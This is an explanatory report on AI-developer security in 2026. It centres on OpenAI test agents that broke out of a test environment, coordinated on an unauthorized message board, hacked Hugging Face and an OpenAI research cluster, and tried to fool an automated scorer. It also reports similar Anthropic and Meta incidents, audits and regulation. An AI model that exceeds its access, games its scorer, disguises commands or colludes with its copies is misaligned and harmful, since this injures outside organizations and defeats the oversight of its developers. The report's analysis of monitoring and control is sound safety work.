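In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or talk to one another, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that was connected to the internet.

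The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet from a training run | An internal team saw some of this around the same time |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the internal service | An alert came the next day, but staff on call advised that the test could continue |
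| July 4 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not connect the activity to a wider attack until July 20 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on July 16 |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert that day started the investigation that exposed the rest |

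OpenAI asked outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were trying to learn from Hugging Face's data how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

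According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator access across several clusters. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

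The Hugging Face incident fills part of the gap left by AISI's simulation, because Hugging Face is a real company with a security team. The agents found several zero-days within days, which would be impressive for a small group of professionals. However, they also used working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face is not a frontier developer guarding its most valuable model.

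Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and it found out that its own agents were behind the break-in when it learned that those credentials had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

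### Why OpenAI took so long

OpenAI took 55 days to understand what its agents were doing after their first unauthorized internet access on May 26. Once it had rebuilt the service, the agents were back on the internet for 11 days before the alert on July 19.

A shortage of alerts explains only part of the delay. After the June 27 alert, staff traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but they let the test continue. The people leading the July 5 response didn't realize how much the agents were communicating. Outside security advisers also found that OpenAI had missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behavior, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

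OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors, so they might do worse against a new kind of attack.

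The agents made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A spy, or a model trying to steal weights, would have more reason to hide and would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

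An 11-day delay would undermine many egress limits. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte weights file in that time if it were compressed to a quarter of its size, but not if it were uncompressed. OpenAI may watch its weights much more closely than it watched these tests. If it doesn't, a thief could finish copying them over a slow connection before OpenAI noticed.

### Agents as insiders

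The incident also exposed weak separation between OpenAI's internal systems. Agents in a test environment gained control of a cluster that supported other research and obtained access tokens for a service that stores cloud secrets. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI's account supports a narrower claim, that they controlled one research cluster and held credentials that might have given them access to other systems.

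An agent differs from a human insider in ways that RAND's OC3 class doesn't capture. It doesn't need to be recruited, its past can't be vetted, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. Those copies tend to make the same mistakes. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. By comparison, Dean assumed that at most 1 percent of privileged employees would be leaking to a foreign state.

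The 90 percent figure applies only to agents that had already found the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. It is still a warning against using two copies of one model for two-party authorization. That safeguard works because two people are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time, and two copies offer much less assurance. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part, so the copies didn't all behave alike, but a developer shouldn't count one copy's approval as an independent check on another.

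A separate reviewer helps more. When OpenAI ran the review system from its coding product on records of the incident, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. It is also an AI model, but it reviews actions instead of working to finish a task. Requiring a person to approve access to weights would be safer still.

### Anthropic, Meta and the wider record

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases dated from April, so detection took up to about three months. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

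The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the environment, had left the machines connected, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, so the misunderstanding shows that even specialists can assume a network is isolated without checking.

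In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs, it recognized that the system was real and continued. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against treating three separate incidents as a trend.

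Anthropic found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Before July 23, it had no such incidents on record because nobody had searched the transcripts thoroughly. Other companies with no recorded incidents may not have searched thoroughly either.

Meta disclosed a case as well. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents reached the systems of real outside organizations. Google isn't in that count, but it may have contained its agents better or disclosed less. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

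Cross reports that AISI found unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, but the tests differed and Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organizations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that an agent in one of the AISI runs tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

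In November, OpenAI disclosed a case closer to ordinary espionage. Hindustan Times reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. The incident was much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is more relevant to insider theft because the copying was designed to be secret.

### Whether agents reached any weights

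In its August account, OpenAI doesn't say whether agents accessed any model's weights. It mentions weights only in describing its response, which included quarantining those of the model mainly responsible. It says that the events didn't affect "customer data, product functionality, or availability", a list that doesn't include weights. Wijk and colleagues can't answer this question because their investigation didn't cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

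Anthropic says more definitely that Claude didn't exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents, and that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems. If that is right, even a model that took over the whole test environment would have had no direct route to the weights.

OpenAI's cleanup shows that it had kept the weights of its research models in several places. It reported that it had locked down the model family by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29, so it needed at least six days to find every version in use. It also removed copies from their original research locations. RAND lists a second, less protected copy of the weights as one way around a developer's main defenses.

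The failure of a test environment is still a poor measure of how well a developer protects its weights. A test environment has to run untrusted code and give agents useful tools, and the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards for these tests. A weight store can be far more restrictive because hardly anyone needs to copy the weights. The agents at OpenAI were also looking for information about a scorer, which takes up little space. One of the larger files they moved was 731 megabytes, and a 2-terabyte weights file is about 2,700 times that size. The public accounts don't indicate that the agents faced an egress limit designed for weights or needed two people's approval to copy weights.

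The incidents are better evidence about detection, because the same company has to recognize an attack on its weights and decide to stop it. A decoy-file test like the one described for ASL-3 would measure protection more directly. A developer could run it with agents that have their normal research access.

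## Outside estimates and official inquiries

None of the five developers publicly claims a RAND level for its own security. A few people who know the field have guessed at one in public, but they explained little about how they reached their guesses. Officials in Brussels, Washington and several US states have started asking about the developers' security. They may learn much more, though most of what companies tell them will probably stay confidential.

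### Three estimates

Jeffrey Ladish worked part-time on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He put most developers between SL2 and SL3 in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which he later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thiergart put most of them slightly higher in her May 2025 talk. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 came out a month earlier.

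| Author | Date | Level | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess", influenced by talks with RAND's authors |
| Dean | April 2025 | Leading American startups at level 2 for weights, reaching level 3 in 2026 | About 1,000 employees could work with the weights |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower | "My estimation" |

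None of these is an inspection. Ladish had seen one company, Anthropic, from the inside, when he and one other part-timer made up its security team. By the time of his talk, the team had grown to a few dozen people and was about to double, and he said he was describing Anthropic as an outsider. He thought most developers could stop opportunistic attackers but not moderately well-funded state operations.

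Thiergart probably had better access, since the SL5 Task Force works with security staff at the companies. But she gave no evidence for her estimate, and it fits poorly with her remark in the same talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 upward, so a company that allowed it had not finished SL2, whatever stronger measures it had elsewhere. Likewise, a company "starting on SL4" may have had only a few SL4 measures.

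The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate inspections would be. The people who made the estimates work in a small field, and Ladish had discussed the subject with two of the people who wrote RAND's report. Guesses can also easily be mistaken for findings when people repeat them. An automatically generated summary under Ladish's post says that most AI labs "are only at Security Level 2-3", without mentioning that he was guessing.

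Thiergart's estimate, the newest of the three, was 18 months old by the end of November 2026. Since she made it, developers have added controls and AI has given attackers better tools, so it could now be too high or too low. It also doesn't show how secure any particular company is. She and Ladish both thought that security varied between companies, but neither ranked them.

### What company ratings measure

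Ratings do name individual companies, and the best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index's July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American A-to-F scale.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
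| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |

None of the six areas is information security. Three of them cover current harms, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Security may affect some of the indicators within these areas, but readers can't work out a security grade from the published totals. A company could raise its overall grade by publishing more about its models without making its weights any harder to steal.

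The index also depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Seven researchers and governance experts assigned the grades from public data and information that the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Its overall grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions, which is a reason to worry about its openness and governance but almost no evidence about whether a criminal gang could copy Grok's weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely models perform in use. The scores also don't certify how well a company protects its weights.

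SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how companies manage risk, mainly by reading their published frameworks, including what they say about protection against theft. A developer scores higher if it states clearly which security measures each dangerous capability would require, as Google DeepMind does by citing RAND levels. But a company can write a precise plan long before it builds the controls, so a good score is evidence of good planning, and no public rating tests whether the controls work.

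### What European officials can demand

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to have adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign the code but is still subject to the Act.

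The code comes closer to the RAND scale than any American law. Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including outside non-state groups and insiders. A late draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text dropped that requirement, so two companies can comply with different goals. The code still requires OpenAI, which names no attackers in its Preparedness Framework, to name some to the European Commission.

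Signatories are expected to take some concrete measures, such as keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights and having outsiders review their security. A register would have helped OpenAI when it had to track down its research models in July 2026. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from it.

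The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine, so these requests carry more weight than a letter from a legislator. The answers don't automatically become public. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, and the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risk. The Commission could therefore learn which attackers each company plans for without the public finding out.

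### American laws on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The act does not set a security level or specify which kinds of attacker developers must defend against, so a developer can comply with a modest target. Developers may also remove details from the public version to protect their security, provided they explain what kind of information they removed and why.

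The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that provision, because nobody would be injured, at least at first. The EU code is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious security breach involving the model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days.

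New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows California's approach but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state sets a RAND security level.

Illinois will add audits from 2028, but their value for weight security depends on the standard that auditors apply. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could pass a company that meets its SL2 target and fail one that narrowly misses an SL4 target, even though the second company's weights are much safer. Auditors could reduce this problem by also assessing which attackers the controls would stop. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that same year, so the first audit results may arrive after the period when they would be most useful.

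### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

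The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the results. The commitments concern what a model might do and don't mention theft, so an auditor could complete the work without looking at how the company stores its weights.

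The companies haven't agreed to publish what the auditors find. They also haven't agreed on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, which would make the results hard to compare even if published. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and they could add weight security then. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

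A separate government report on the risks and opportunities of AI should follow by early February 2027. On October 4, Trump announced the interagency group that will write the report and gave the group 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

The June executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closer to the subject. It declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the tests it sets up measure a model's hacking ability, not how well its developer protects it, and the process is classified. Its references to cybersecurity and insider risk for frontier models concern the precautions that apply when developers give the government access. Those precautions also matter, because if that access ever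 included the weights, there would be one more place from which they could be stolen.

Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still couldn't read the detailed framework in mid-October. The framework may contain undisclosed security conditions for developers.

| Instrument | Force | Attacker or level | What becomes public |
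|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Each company names its own attackers; no fixed level | Summaries, where needed |
| California's act | Binding since January 2026 | None | The framework, with redactions |
| New York's act | Binding from January 2027 | None | The framework, with redactions |
| June executive order | Voluntary | A threshold for models' hacking ability, none for developers' security | No results; the tests are classified |
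| White House accord | Voluntary | None | Nothing required |

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have asked the most direct questions. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including all five covered here (they addressed Google rather than Google DeepMind). They asked each company whether it believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces the text.

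They also asked how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed. This would be one of the most useful figures a developer could disclose, because Dean's estimate and much of the argument between Habryka and Anthropic's staff rested largely on it. Other questions covered how companies vet employees, how many Chinese nationals can access the weights, and whether the company would tell the government about a suspected theft. An honest answer to the last question would show how much of the gap in California's act companies fill voluntarily.

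The senators wanted replies by May 26. No reply is publicly known, although the companies may have answered in private.

Former officials raised related concerns at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, expected China's intelligence service to be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterintelligence "has lagged way behind". The White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, although it had set one up for quantum research. The testimony was mostly about how little help developers get against spies, and no witness estimated how strong the developers' own defenses were.

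In August, Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to ask how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models, and he requested a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). His question suggests that Congress, at least, didn't have a good answer.

On September 30, the day after the White House accord, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's current name). He asked what protections the companies had and requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He warned that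 theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

Khanna's request for data on failed attempts is particularly valuable, because a clean record is much stronger evidence of good security if a company has stopped 40 serious attempts than if nobody has attacked it. But companies can count only the attempts they notice, and they are most likely to miss those by the most skilled attackers.

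The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and no reply to Khanna had become public by December. He can't force them to reply, because a committee member from the minority party can't issue a subpoena alone.

### Why proof is hard

A developer would find it hard to answer these letters publicly, because the most convincing evidence for a security level is a description of exactly how the defenses work, which is also what an attacker most wants to read. If a developer published the names of the people who approve access, for example, a spy agency would know whom to recruit.

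Disclosing only the security level still gives attackers some information. A company that admitted to being at SL2 would be telling criminal gangs that an attempt might succeed. A company that claimed SL4 would reveal less, because a state planning a theft would presumably prepare for strong defenses anyway. Companies with weak security therefore have the best excuse for silence, but companies with strong security can use the same excuse. This makes silence weak evidence of poor security, whereas in many markets buyers can reasonably assume the worst of a seller who withholds information.

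Even if a developer disclosed every control, an assessor couldn't rule out a route to the weights that nobody has thought of. The developer's systems also keep changing, so a new cloud partner or a hurried exception for one research team could make last month's assessment wrong.

### What a confidential audit could establish

Auditors who work in secret avoid the first obstacle. With full access, they could count the copies of the weights and the people who can reach them, check that egress limits cover every connection, and read the list of exceptions. They could also compare past alerts with how staff responded. At OpenAI, that comparison might have revealed before July that people had seen the agents misbehaving and let the test continue.

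The public would need only a short summary of the result, such as the security level examined, the date, the systems covered and whether the auditors found serious gaps. Investors similarly see a financial auditor's opinion but not the working papers. If the result was bad, the auditors could delay publishing it for a few months while the developer fixed the problems.

An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are a possible alternative. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that they assess the government's tests of AI models. The centers have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and they don't rely on developers' money. Liu's proposal concerns the models' hacking ability, but the same qualities would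 suit an audit of weight security.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor adds time and expense. Security audits carry a further risk, because an organization that had inspected all five developers would hold a list of the weaknesses in each, and a spy agency might find the auditor easier to steal from than the developers.

### What a test attack could establish

A test attack can show whether the controls work together, and outsiders have begun some of this testing. In October 2026, METR attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and thezvi summed up the result as "More work left to do." The attack tested only one layer of the defenses around the weights.

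A successful test attack is far more informative than a failed one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company meets Dean's standard, under which the matching attacker fails 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that such an attacker would succeed half the time against a company that falls short. If a test team steals the decoy weights at the first attempt, the chance that the company meets the standard drops to about 9 percent. If the team fails, it rises only to about 66 percent.

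Repeated failures would be more convincing, but they soon become expensive. After ten independent failures, an observer could say with 95 percent confidence that the attacker's success rate was below 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row. The table multiplies these numbers of attempts by RAND's upper budget for a single operation.

| Attacker the team imitates | One attempt | Ten attempts | 59 attempts |
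|---|---|---|---|
| OC3, such as a crime syndicate | $1 million | $10 million | $59 million |
| OC4, a standard operation by a leading state | $10 million | $100 million | $590 million |
| OC5, a state's top-priority operation | $1 billion | $10 billion | $59 billion |

A frontier developer could afford ten attempts at the OC3 level and perhaps a few at OC4. At OC5, a complete test would cost about as much as the full-scale data centers Nevo proposed, or more. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the team would learn from each one and the company would fix the weaknesses it exposed.

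The company can save money by giving the test team a starting point inside, such as a hacked laptop or an ordinary employee's account. The team can then test the inner defenses without spending months on the outer ones. This is also the most practical way to imitate an insider, because a test team can't lawfully threaten a researcher's family or spend years placing an agent on the staff. Those are among the methods a state would be most likely to use, so the tests that developers can afford are best suited to checking a claim of SL3. A claim of SL4 or SL5 would have to rest much more on auditors' judgment and on what intelligence agencies know about how states steal.
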